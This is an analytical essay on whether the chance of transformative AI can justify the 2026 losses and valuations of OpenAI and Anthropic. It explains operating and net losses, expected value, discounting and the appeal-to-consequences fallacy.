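# Can the prospect of transformative AI justify loss-making AI companies?

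## The companies' losses, their prices and the basic terms

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Customers pay a subscription, a fee for each workplace user, or a charge based on how much their own software uses a model. Much of the companies' spending goes on compute, the chips and data centres that train the models and run them for customers. Both companies made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, and investors value each at more than $800 billion.

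One defence of such prices is that if AI comes to do most of the work that people now do, the company that supplies it could earn so much that a few years of losses would hardly matter. Critics object that this defence is mostly about how good success would be, and leaves out how likely it is and how the company plans to achieve it. Judging between these views requires some figures and a few terms from accounting and finance.

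### The latest figures

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its costs were roughly twice its revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow*, cites company documents seen by the Wall Street Journal that put the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion a quarter earlier. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. "Adjusted" means the company has left out some of those costs, typically pay in shares.

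OpenAI is a private company, so its price comes from funding rounds. The March 2026 round valued it at $852 billion, the figure Peterson uses in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), an economist's study of what such prices require. By October, OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to Ishtiaque's *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (2026).

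Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took these numbers from the prospectus for the company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic sold the shares in November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

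| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion (109% of revenue) | profit of about $2.5 billion (15% of revenue) |
| Operating result with all costs in | loss of about $13.6 billion (an inference, explained below) | loss of $567 million |
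| Valuation | $852 billion (March 2026 funding round) | $1.5 trillion (November 2026 share sale) |

OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion leaves out costs that Anthropic's $567 million loss includes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, which works out at about $13.6 billion. Pay in shares probably explains most of the $2.7 billion difference between that and the adjusted figure. OpenAI's loss is far larger than Anthropic's on either measure.

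The revenue figures are not quite comparable either. Dina notes that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud seller that keeps $20, the first method records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the second records revenue of $80. The profit is the same, but a company using the first method looks bigger. Anthropic's lead in revenue may therefore be somewhat smaller than it looks, but Peterson found too little public information to put both companies on the same basis.

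### What "loss" means

In the same three months, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. All three figures are correct, but each includes different items.

The adjusted profit leaves out pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity. Neither takes cash out of the company. Share pay is still a cost to the owners, because each share given to an employee reduces their stake, so the operating loss is the more cautious figure. The company blames that loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted by Nolan). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term compute cost $5 billion in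 the quarter. If cheaper capacity arrives on time and customers fill it, this loss could go away without any great change in what AI can do.

Net loss adjusts the operating result for everything else in the accounts, including taxes, interest and changes in the value of what the company owes. Anthropic's prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that this was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, and that $72.4 billion of it came from a single accounting charge. Over the first nine months of the year, the net loss reached $104 billion and the charge $94 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

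The charge arose from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and lets the lender take ten shares, each worth $10, in place of repayment. If the shares rise to $50 each, the lender can take $500 worth. The company now owes $400 more in value than it borrowed, so its accounts show a $400 loss, even though it has spent no cash and investors value it more highly. Anthropic's reported loss grew in this way as its estimated value rose. Reuters, in *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), distinguished the charge from cash costs tied to the company's operations. Existing shareholders do bear a real cost, because the noteholders get shares for less than they are worth. But the charge does not affect whether Anthropic can sell its models for more than they cost to make and run.

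OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites an OpenAI income statement in which the net loss was $60.4 billion and the operating loss $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. It attributes the roughly $40 billion difference between the two losses to the same kind of revaluation. OpenAI, though, still has a very large loss without the revaluation.

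Anthropic was in much the same position in 2025. By Peterson's account, its operating loss that year exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or more than $1.70 per dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 it was losing about three cents per dollar. Sales growth accounted for most of the improvement, which happened within a year. A heavy operating loss can therefore be temporary in an ordinary business, though Anthropic's example doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's loss will shrink in the same way.

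Investors ultimately care most about free cash flow, which is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. A company that buys a data centre pays for it now but spreads the cost over several years in its operating accounts, so free cash flow looks worse than the operating result. Pay in shares has the opposite effect, because it lowers the operating result without using cash. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the half-year of its $80.7 billion net loss. He does not say whether that is before or after investment, so it may not be free cash flow. Still, it shows that the net loss is a poor guide to whether the company is running out of money.

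### What the prices mean

When a private company raises money, the headline price is usually a post-money valuation, which is the value the deal puts on the whole company, including the new cash. OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, for example, combines the $730 billion that investors thought the company was worth before the deal with the $122 billion they committed. The new investors were therefore buying a stake of about 14%, not paying $852 billion for the whole company.

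Peterson points out that such a figure can overstate what the business is worth, because investors in private rounds often buy preferred shares, and the price of those shares is then applied to every share, including ordinary shares that lack the same protections. He adds that some of the investors also sell computing services to the companies. They may gain from those sales as well as from their shares, so the price they accept doesn't reflect only the return they expect from the shares.

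Anthropic now has a market price, which removes some of these doubts but raises another, because the company's value depends on which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion valuation in the share sale is fully diluted, as Inquisitr noted in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning it includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and others have a right to. On the first day of trading, Google Finance, in *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share. The total was lower even though the share price was higher, so Google Finance was counting fewer shares. On the morning of 4 December the price was $114.44, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that price, Anthropic is worth about $2.1 trillion on the fuller count and about $1.5 trillion on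 the narrower one.

Companies like to set their prices against a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors it ended September with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. Its actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was only about $22 billion, according to the quarterly figures Dina gives. A run rate is useful for a company that grows by half in a quarter, because the latest month is a better guide to the next few than last winter's sales are. But it assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace, and it is not money the company has received.

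### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most human work. The definition doesn't depend on what kind of system causes the change.

Companies and investors more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some define it as an ability, such as matching people at most intellectual tasks, and others as an economic result. The difference matters to shareholders because knowing when AGI will arrive is not enough to predict when it will make money. A system could pass every test of ability and still take many years to alter the economy, because firms have to reorganise around it, regulators have to allow it and someone has to build enough data centres to run it. A set of narrower systems might also transform the economy even if no one would call any of them generally intelligent.

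### Expected value and discounting

Expected value is the standard way to weigh a gain that may not come. One multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

If a ticket costs $10 and has a 5% chance of paying $300, and otherwise pays nothing, its expected value is 0.05 × $300 = $15. That is more than the price, so on this measure the ticket is a good buy, even though nineteen in twenty buyers lose their $10. If the chance falls to 2%, the expected value is $6 and the ticket is a bad buy. The break-even chance is one in thirty, so a seller who talks only about the $300 has not given the buyer enough information to judge whether the ticket is worth its price.

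Money that comes late is worth less than money now, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which one marks future money down. A sum F due in t years, at a discount rate r, is worth today

PV = F / (1 + r)ᵗ

Discounted at 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 1/1.10¹⁰, or about 39 cents today. At 15% it is worth about 25 cents. A dollar due in twenty years is worth about 15 cents at 10% and 6 cents at 15%. Investors ask for a higher rate when the income is riskier, and Peterson uses both 10% and 15% for the AI companies, with 15% as his reference case. Some investors also raise the rate to allow for the chance that a company fails altogether. If they then multiply the payoff by the probability of success, they count that risk twice.

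Now suppose that the $10 ticket pays out in ten years. Its expected payoff is still $15, but discounted at 10% a year, that is worth only $5.78 today, which is less than the ticket costs. The chance of winning would have to be about 8.6% for the ticket to be worth its price.

The same arithmetic applies to a company. An investor who pays $1 trillion for a whole company, receives nothing for ten years and wants 10% a year needs an expected payoff of about $2.6 trillion at the end. If there is only a one in ten chance of any payoff, it has to be about $26 trillion. A payoff of that size would not be absurd if AI took over most human work, which is why people make the argument. But that doesn't show that such a payoff is likely, or that it would go to this investor.

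### The question

The transformative-AI thesis is the claim that an AI developer's possible gains from transformative AI justify its current price and losses. Critics sometimes call this an appeal to consequences, the error of judging whether a claim is true by whether its truth would be welcome. The question is whether a large possible gain can justify the losses, and what else defenders of the thesis have to show.

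Justifying the losses by a future gain requires estimates of the gain's size, probability and date, and some reason to think that it would reach the company's owners. Economists use the term value capture for the share of a technology's benefits that its maker keeps as income, and the share can be small. Peterson observes that firms with factories or distribution networks may take part of the profit from a new technology in place of its inventor. Anthropic's owners face a further limit because the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated public purpose, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any company relying on a future gain also needs cash and a plan to stay in business until the gain arrives.

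Another approach is a reverse valuation, which starts from a company's price and works out the revenue and margins that would justify it. This avoids guessing what transformative AI would be worth, but it still requires judging whether the revenue is plausible.

The prospect of transformative AI is needed to justify different things at each company. Anthropic's operating loss is about 3% of its revenue, and it makes a profit before share-based pay and the charitable charges. A loss that small hardly needs such a justification, but the company's price does. At the share sale, it was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has to justify both a high price and its losses, since it spends more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in.

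## The argument that transformative AI makes the losses worth bearing

Defenders of the transformative-AI thesis seldom state it in full. In its strongest form it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a real chance that AI will come to do most human work within a period that matters to investors.
2. If it does, customers will pay the suppliers of that AI far more each year than AI developers earn today.
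3. The developer in question has a real chance of being one of those suppliers, and of keeping enough of the income as profit for its shareholders.
4. It can have that chance only by spending more than it earns now, and it can raise enough money to last until the profit arrives.
5. The possible profits, multiplied by their probability and discounted to today, exceed the company's price, even after allowing for the further money it will need.

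Conclusion: the developer's present price and losses are justified.

The argument doesn't require transformative AI to be likely. A one-in-ten chance can be enough if the profits would be large and come soon. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, while their possible gain has no such limit, which strengthens the argument. A developer may also do well from ordinary software even if AI never does most human work, so the chance of transformative AI only has to justify the part of the share price that ordinary sales don't. This helps the case for Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in a quarter, more than the case for a laboratory that sells nothing.

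Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. For example, AI could do most human work, but competition could push its price down to the cost of running it, so that customers got nearly all the benefit. Someone who talks only about the size of the payoff gives just the second of the five premises, which is why they are accused of appealing to consequences.

### What OpenAI told its first investors

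OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and would work only on new AI technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to figure out how to create a return for investors "only once we've created safe AGI".

Two months later the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the business would work. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes his answer. Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to, and that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When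 the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but that "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen".

The business professor Rory McDonald thinks Altman was "at least partly joking" (McDonald, 2026, *When good money goes bad*). Merchant thinks he was serious, and the March announcement supports Merchant, since OpenAI had already said in writing that the question of returns would wait until after AGI.

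The soft promise is an incomplete argument. A very able system might well think of profitable things to do, but rivals with equally able systems could ask the same question and compete away the profit. The company would also need money from elsewhere to cover the years before the system existed. In October 2019, a few months after Microsoft had invested $1 billion, Altman said that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

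OpenAI also capped its investors' returns. Those in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. TechCrunch compared the offer to "great terms on Martian real estate". OpenAI justified the high cap by saying it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

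With returns capped, an investor could calculate the lowest chance of success worth accepting. Suppose that success would pay the full 100 times after ten years and failure would pay nothing. The investor would break even at a 1% chance of success without discounting, about 2.6% with a discount rate of 10%, and about 4% with a rate of 15%. Someone could reasonably have thought that a promising laboratory of about 100 people had that chance of success. But OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and with a cap of ten times, the break-even chance at a 10% discount rate is about 26%.

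Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI later warned on its website that investors could lose all their money and should think of the investment as a donation (heise online, *Investments are donations*). The company added that it was hard to tell "what role money will play" once AGI exists (NDTV, *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*).

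The transformative-AI thesis measures the payoff in dollars, and a dollar is worth only what it can buy. If AI made most goods very cheap, a dollar of profit would buy more than it does now. If governments taxed away the gains, or if the things people still competed for were not for sale, it would buy less. So transformative AI, which is supposed to produce the payoff, would also make it harder to value. This difficulty does not seem to have deterred investors much, since SoftBank led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

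### From a promise to a growth forecast

OpenAI has since abandoned most of these terms. In a May 2025 letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the company had not contemplated products or a business model in its early days. He said it now needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. It would drop the cap and give everyone ordinary stock.

That change took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now benefit in proportion from any rise in the company's value, and the page no longer carries the donation warning. A trace of the cap remains, because the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, will receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the time of the change, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was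 worth about $500 billion. Other shareholders would therefore start to give up part of their gains at a value of roughly $5 trillion, or somewhat more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime.

Altman's defence of the losses has changed as well. In late 2025 he described the spending as "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing steeply, from ChatGPT and selling computing services among other things (Fortune, 2025). Investors can check this claim about customers every quarter, which they could not do with the soft promise. The technology writer M.G. Siegler doubts that ordinary growth would be enough, arguing in *AGI or Bust* that OpenAI has signed such large deals that AI "simply working at a smaller scale" can no longer pay for them.

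Safe Superintelligence takes the 2019 approach further. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's March 2019 announcement, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Investors valued the company at about $5 billion that September and at $32 billion in April 2025, when it still had no product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever left open whether it would still go straight to superintelligence.

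The firm had no sales, so nearly all of that $32 billion valuation had to rest on the chance of a very powerful AI or of a larger company buying the firm for its researchers. The case shows that some investors will pay for such a chance alone, but it is little evidence of whether they are right to. The sum is also small compared with the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four versions of the argument

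Different people defend heavy spending on AI with different claims. There are at least four, and an objection to one may not refute the others.

The boldest version of the argument is that any sum is worth spending because the prize is practically unlimited. Altman came close to this at Stanford University in 2024, when he told students, of OpenAI burning $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, "I don't care, I genuinely don't." Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, took him to mean that AGI would justify any cost. But Altman added a condition, "as long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills", which is what worries critics.

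Altman has also said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The light cone is everything a signal sent from here could ever reach. Altman added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". He was using the size of the prize as a reason to limit investors' returns, so the remark gives little support to a high share price. More generally, if the prize is unlimited, any company with any chance of winning it is worth any price, and investors can't tell a good deal from a bad one.

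The expected-value version avoids this by putting numbers on the payoff and its probability, so an investor can use it to decide when to refuse. Mowshowitz's post quotes an estimate that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about its share of the gains. If OpenAI were worth that much with transformative AI and nothing without it, its recent target price of $1.25 trillion would be fair at about a 4% chance of transformative AI, before discounting. Mowshowitz rejects the projection as a basis for valuing the company, and the result depends almost entirely on that one very uncertain number.

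The odds and the payoff also have to refer to the same event. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI has no well-defined business model, and cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as reaching at least $100 billion in profits. AGI is certain to be profitable under that definition. But an investor who uses it can't take the odds from a forecast of when AI will match people at intellectual tasks, because a system might do that and earn much less.

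A third claim is that the first company to reach AGI will win everything. The usual reasoning is that an AI able to do AI research would improve itself faster than rivals could catch up. OpenAI's original structure partly reflected this idea, but in the 2025 letter Altman wrote that the capped-profit arrangement had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", and not in a world of "many great AGI companies".

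Recent figures also show that an early lead in this market can be lost. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a comparable product on sale, yet Anthropic now reports more revenue. This is only indirect evidence about transformative AI, which neither company has built. McDonald notes that growing fast at a loss can make sense where each new customer makes the product more useful to others and where switching to a rival is costly, but he adds that these conditions are much rarer than founders and their backers claim.

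Even if one company did take everything, that would not make AI companies as a group worth more. Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion and five companies are equally likely to win it. Each company's chance has an expected value of $2 trillion, which is what each would get for certain if they shared the prize equally. A winner-takes-all market therefore makes each company a riskier investment without raising its expected value. It also encourages waste, because if each company spends up to $2 trillion on its chance, together they could spend the whole prize.

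The last, defensive version of the argument is that staying out is riskier than overspending. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Alphabet could put any excess equipment to other uses.

A company with a large existing business can have good reason to spend on AI at a loss, even if AI never earns much. If a company worth $2 trillion faces a 10% chance of losing half its value to a rival's AI by doing nothing, its expected loss is $100 billion, so it could reasonably spend up to that much on protecting itself. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot justify their losses in the same way, because they have no older business to protect and would find it harder to put surplus data centres to other uses.

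Companies that supply chips and computing capacity benefit when others use this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions against reading the large technology companies' spending as a forecast that transformative AI is near, because they may just be afraid that a competitor will get there first. Siegler points to a more immediate motive. When he was writing, companies that announced deals with OpenAI often saw their own share prices rise, and those that held back risked looking like laggards. A supplier whose share price rises this way can profit from a deal whether or not OpenAI ever earns a return.

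### The 2023 calculation

Two sceptics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), give the clearest worked example of the expected-value version of the argument. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, puts the chance at 0.4%. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a stricter standard than doing most human work. Sanders worked at OpenAI but was not writing on its behalf.

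In an appendix on what investors seemed to believe, they supposed that such AI would be worth $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy at the time. They gave Anthropic a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years:

$100 trillion × 10% × 10% × 10 = $10 trillion

This is before discounting. They considered $100 trillion low because they expected AI that could do most human work to be worth several times today's world output.

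Anthropic had reportedly just raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion, one 2,500th of $10 trillion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred that the company and its investors did not collectively believe it had a chance of inventing transformative AGI by 2043 and capturing its value. They drew a similar conclusion about Alphabet, which had $115 billion in cash and could easily have hired many more AI researchers if it had expected them to pay off. They considered both cases decent but imperfect evidence that informed people did not expect transformative AGI by 2043.

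Discounting removes much of the apparent gap. If the 10% is Anthropic's chance of success once the technology exists, and the income starts in 2043, the $10 trillion was worth about $1 trillion in 2023 at a discount rate of 10%, or about $350 billion at 15%. A $4 billion price then implies a 0.4% or 1.1% chance that transformative AGI arrives by 2043. The lower figure happens to match the sceptics' forecast, so an investor who accepted all their numbers and wanted 10% a year would have paid about what investors did pay.

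A harder problem is that the price alone can't separate doubts about the technology from doubts about the company. Suppose investors had given Anthropic a 1% chance of capturing 1% of the value. The prize would shrink from $10 trillion to $100 billion, or about $10 billion after discounting at a 10% rate. The same $4 billion price would then imply about a 40% chance of transformative AGI. Investors in 2023 could have thought the technology quite likely but doubted that a young company with little revenue would be the one to profit from it.

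The calculation also counts everything Anthropic captures as profit for its 2023 owners. In practice, the company would have running costs and would have to sell more shares to pay for its growth. It has since raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in a later round, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. The November share sale and a private placement brought in about $119.5 billion more, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together these sums are more than 50 times what the company was worth in early 2023, and the new investors own a share of any future profits.

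Anthropic's valuation has risen even faster than the amounts it has raised. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in the February round and $965 billion in the later one. The share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than 360 times the 2023 figure. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 3 December they reached $122.14, which raised its value to nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

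If the low price in 2023 was evidence that investors thought transformative AI unlikely, the price in 2026 should be evidence that they now think it likely. The table repeats the calculation starting from 2026, using the $1.5 trillion price. It keeps the assumption that Anthropic has a 10% chance of capturing $10 trillion a year for ten years if transformative AI arrives, and assumes that the company is worth nothing otherwise.

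| Year the income starts | Value in 2026 if transformative AI were certain (10% and 15% discount rates) | Odds of transformative AI needed to justify $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $4.6 trillion and $3.3 trillion | 32% and 45% |
| 2035 | $2.9 trillion and $1.6 trillion | 52% and 91% |
| 2043 | $1.3 trillion and $0.5 trillion | Over 100%, so the price cannot be justified |

On these assumptions, investors would have to believe that transformative AI is fairly likely and fairly close. If the income did not start until 2043, the price would not be justified even if transformative AI were certain.

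But Anthropic would now be worth something even without transformative AI. Merchant reported in December 2024 that the company expected about $850 million of revenue for that year, and it now takes in 20 times as much in a quarter. Ordinary sales therefore support some of the $1.5 trillion, and a lower probability of transformative AI is enough to justify the rest. Investors may also give Anthropic a better than 10% chance of being among the winners, now that it earns more than OpenAI. The rise in its price is good evidence that investors expect the company to earn far more than they expected in 2023, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to do most human work.

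## The objection that this is an appeal to consequences

In logic, an appeal to consequences is the error of concluding that something is true because it would be good if it were, or false because it would be bad. ICAR's *Ad consequentiam*, an entry in a French research laboratory's dictionary of argumentation, gives the example that God must exist because otherwise very many people are praying for nothing. That would be sad, but it is no evidence about whether God exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes someone who refuses to believe that a senator appears in an embarrassing video, because the senator would then be a liar.

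Some appeals to consequences are reasonable. In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), the philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. The doctor's conclusion is about what the patient should do, and the likely results of an act are a proper reason for or against it. The conclusions about God and the senator are about what is true, which doesn't depend on what anyone would like.

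Other writers on logic make the same distinction. *And then you are left holding the baby!* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) treats it as reasonable to argue that people should do something because it leads to a good result, but as a fallacy to argue that something is true because it leads to a good result. The Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, accepts consequences as reasons for a plan but not for a proposition.

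Buying a share is an act, so an investor has to consider what it might lead to. But the decision also depends on matters of fact, such as how likely the company is to succeed. Walton describes legislators who are debating whether to build a dam and pause to ask engineers and ecologists about its cost and effects before returning to the decision. If a legislator told the engineers that the dam must be safe because the valley needs electricity, the legislator would be treating a reason to want the dam as evidence that it is safe. An investor makes the same mistake by treating the size of a possible payoff as evidence that it is likely.

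### Two arguments for buying the same shares

Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion. If it builds transformative AI and profits from it, its current shareholders will have $40 trillion in ten years. Otherwise, they will have nothing. Here are two arguments for buying the shares.

| Step | Fallacious argument | Argument with a sound form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the company succeeds, its present shareholders will have $40 trillion in ten years. | If the company succeeds, its present shareholders will have $40 trillion in ten years. |
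| 2 | That would be an extraordinary gain. | The company's technical results, finances and rivals suggest that it has a 10% chance. |
| 3 | So the company will probably succeed. | So the expected payoff is $4 trillion, worth about $1.5 trillion today at a discount rate of 10%. |
| 4 | So the shares are worth buying at $1 trillion. | That is more than $1 trillion, so the shares are worth buying. |

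The arguments differ at step 2, which includes evidence about the company's chances in one but only a restatement that the gain would be large in the fallacious one. An argument with a sound form can still lead to the wrong answer, because the 10% estimate could be wrong. If the chance is really 5%, below the break-even chance of about 6.5%, the shares are worth about $0.8 trillion and the same calculation becomes a reason not to buy. The fallacious argument would lead to the same answer whatever the chance of success, because that chance isn't part of it.

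Few people would state the fallacy so bluntly, but it is harder to spot in vaguer language. Van Eemeren and Garssen tested this by asking 31 adult volunteers with no training in argumentation to rate the last remark in each of 35 short invented conversations, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

Open appeals to consequences scored 2.1 on average. In one, a speaker says the sun will plausibly never stop working, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. Ambiguously worded versions scored 3.1. In one, a speaker says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would help men get jobs and promotions. That could be a claim about men or advice on how to think about them, and the reason supports only the advice. Sound practical arguments scored 5.6. The ambiguous wording clearly raised the score, though the sample was small and the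 volunteers still found the disguised fallacy unreasonable.

Investors often use similar wording. "We should treat this company as the winner" could be a forecast that it will win, or advice to own some shares in case it does. The size of the prize helps support the advice but not the forecast.

### Questions that test a practical argument

Walton attaches a list of critical questions to each common type of argument. A practical argument is in doubt if its defender can't answer them. Four of the questions matter most here, and they take different forms for an investor and for the company.

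| Question | For someone buying the shares | For a company running losses |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the result? | What is the chance that this company's shareholders will profit? | What is the chance of success if the company spends the money? |
| Does the act bring it about? | Does the purchase give the buyer a lasting share of the profits? | Does the spending raise the chance of success? |
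| What does it cost? | How much could the buyer lose, and how far will later share sales shrink the stake? | How much more money will the company need, and on what terms? |
| What are the alternatives? | Would a rival, a supplier or a broad fund be a better use of the money? | Could the company get the same result by spending less, or later? |

An investor can profit from a company's success without doing anything to cause it. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company. Managers who defend a loss must also show that the spending behind it improves the company's prospects, because otherwise the loss isn't worth bearing. Even if success were certain to be enormously valuable, a company could still waste money pursuing it.

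The question about costs includes side effects. Walton, in *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining*, notes that just asking about a plan's other consequences can cast doubt on it. For example, a company that sells shares to cover its losses may improve its chances and still leave its existing owners worse off, if their stake shrinks by more than the company's value rises.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points out in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* that Yahoo was an early leader on the internet, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia were early leaders in smartphones. Those industries did very well, but other companies came to dominate them. So an investor who is sure that AI will transform the economy still needs a reason to choose a particular developer over its competitors or the companies that supply them all.

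Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that many of the argument types Walton accepts are fallacious by the standard of reaching true beliefs and correct choices. In its simplest version, the argument from consequences is only that an act would plausibly have good results, so one should do it. Someone might agree with Lumer because this reasoning would support almost any investment, including a lottery ticket. Separating good investments from bad ones depends mostly on the critical questions, some of which need numerical answers.

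### Treating the size of the prize as evidence

The objection applies most directly when a company or its supporters describe an ever larger market but say little about the chance of winning it. McDonald gives the example of SpaceX, which began with rockets, added satellite internet, merged with the AI developer xAI and then told investors about plans for AI computers in orbit. McDonald thinks each new ambition served to justify a higher valuation before the company's finances supported it, and calls this pattern a "Ponzi scheme of ambition", a phrase taken from the analyst Anand Sanwal.

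A larger market raises the possible payoff, but each added venture also has to work, so the chance of achieving the whole plan can fall as the plan grows. If the payoff doubles and the chance falls by two thirds, the expected value drops by a third. An investor who hears only about the larger market can't tell whether the expected value has risen or fallen.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, makes the broader complaint that AGI is "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It says people justify both the investment in AI and the harm to others by pointing to problems that AGI will solve later. It adds that people who promised technical fixes in the past had to show how the technology would solve the problem, whereas supporters of AGI offer little beyond the assertion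 that everything will change.

An explanation of how something will happen is useful because other people can check its steps. If a company says it will earn $100 billion a year by doing accountancy, investors can find out how well its models do accounts, what accountants cost and whether clients are switching. If it says only that AGI will be immensely valuable, they have much less to check. Merchant similarly argues that, in OpenAI's early years, its story about the technology eclipsed the need for a business model.

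Altman's soft promise of 2019 left the chance of success unsupported, but this is a somewhat different fault from the fallacy, since he did not argue that the AI was likely because the return would be large. Evidence can supply the missing support, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since supplied part of it. That revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but not that AI will come to do most human work.

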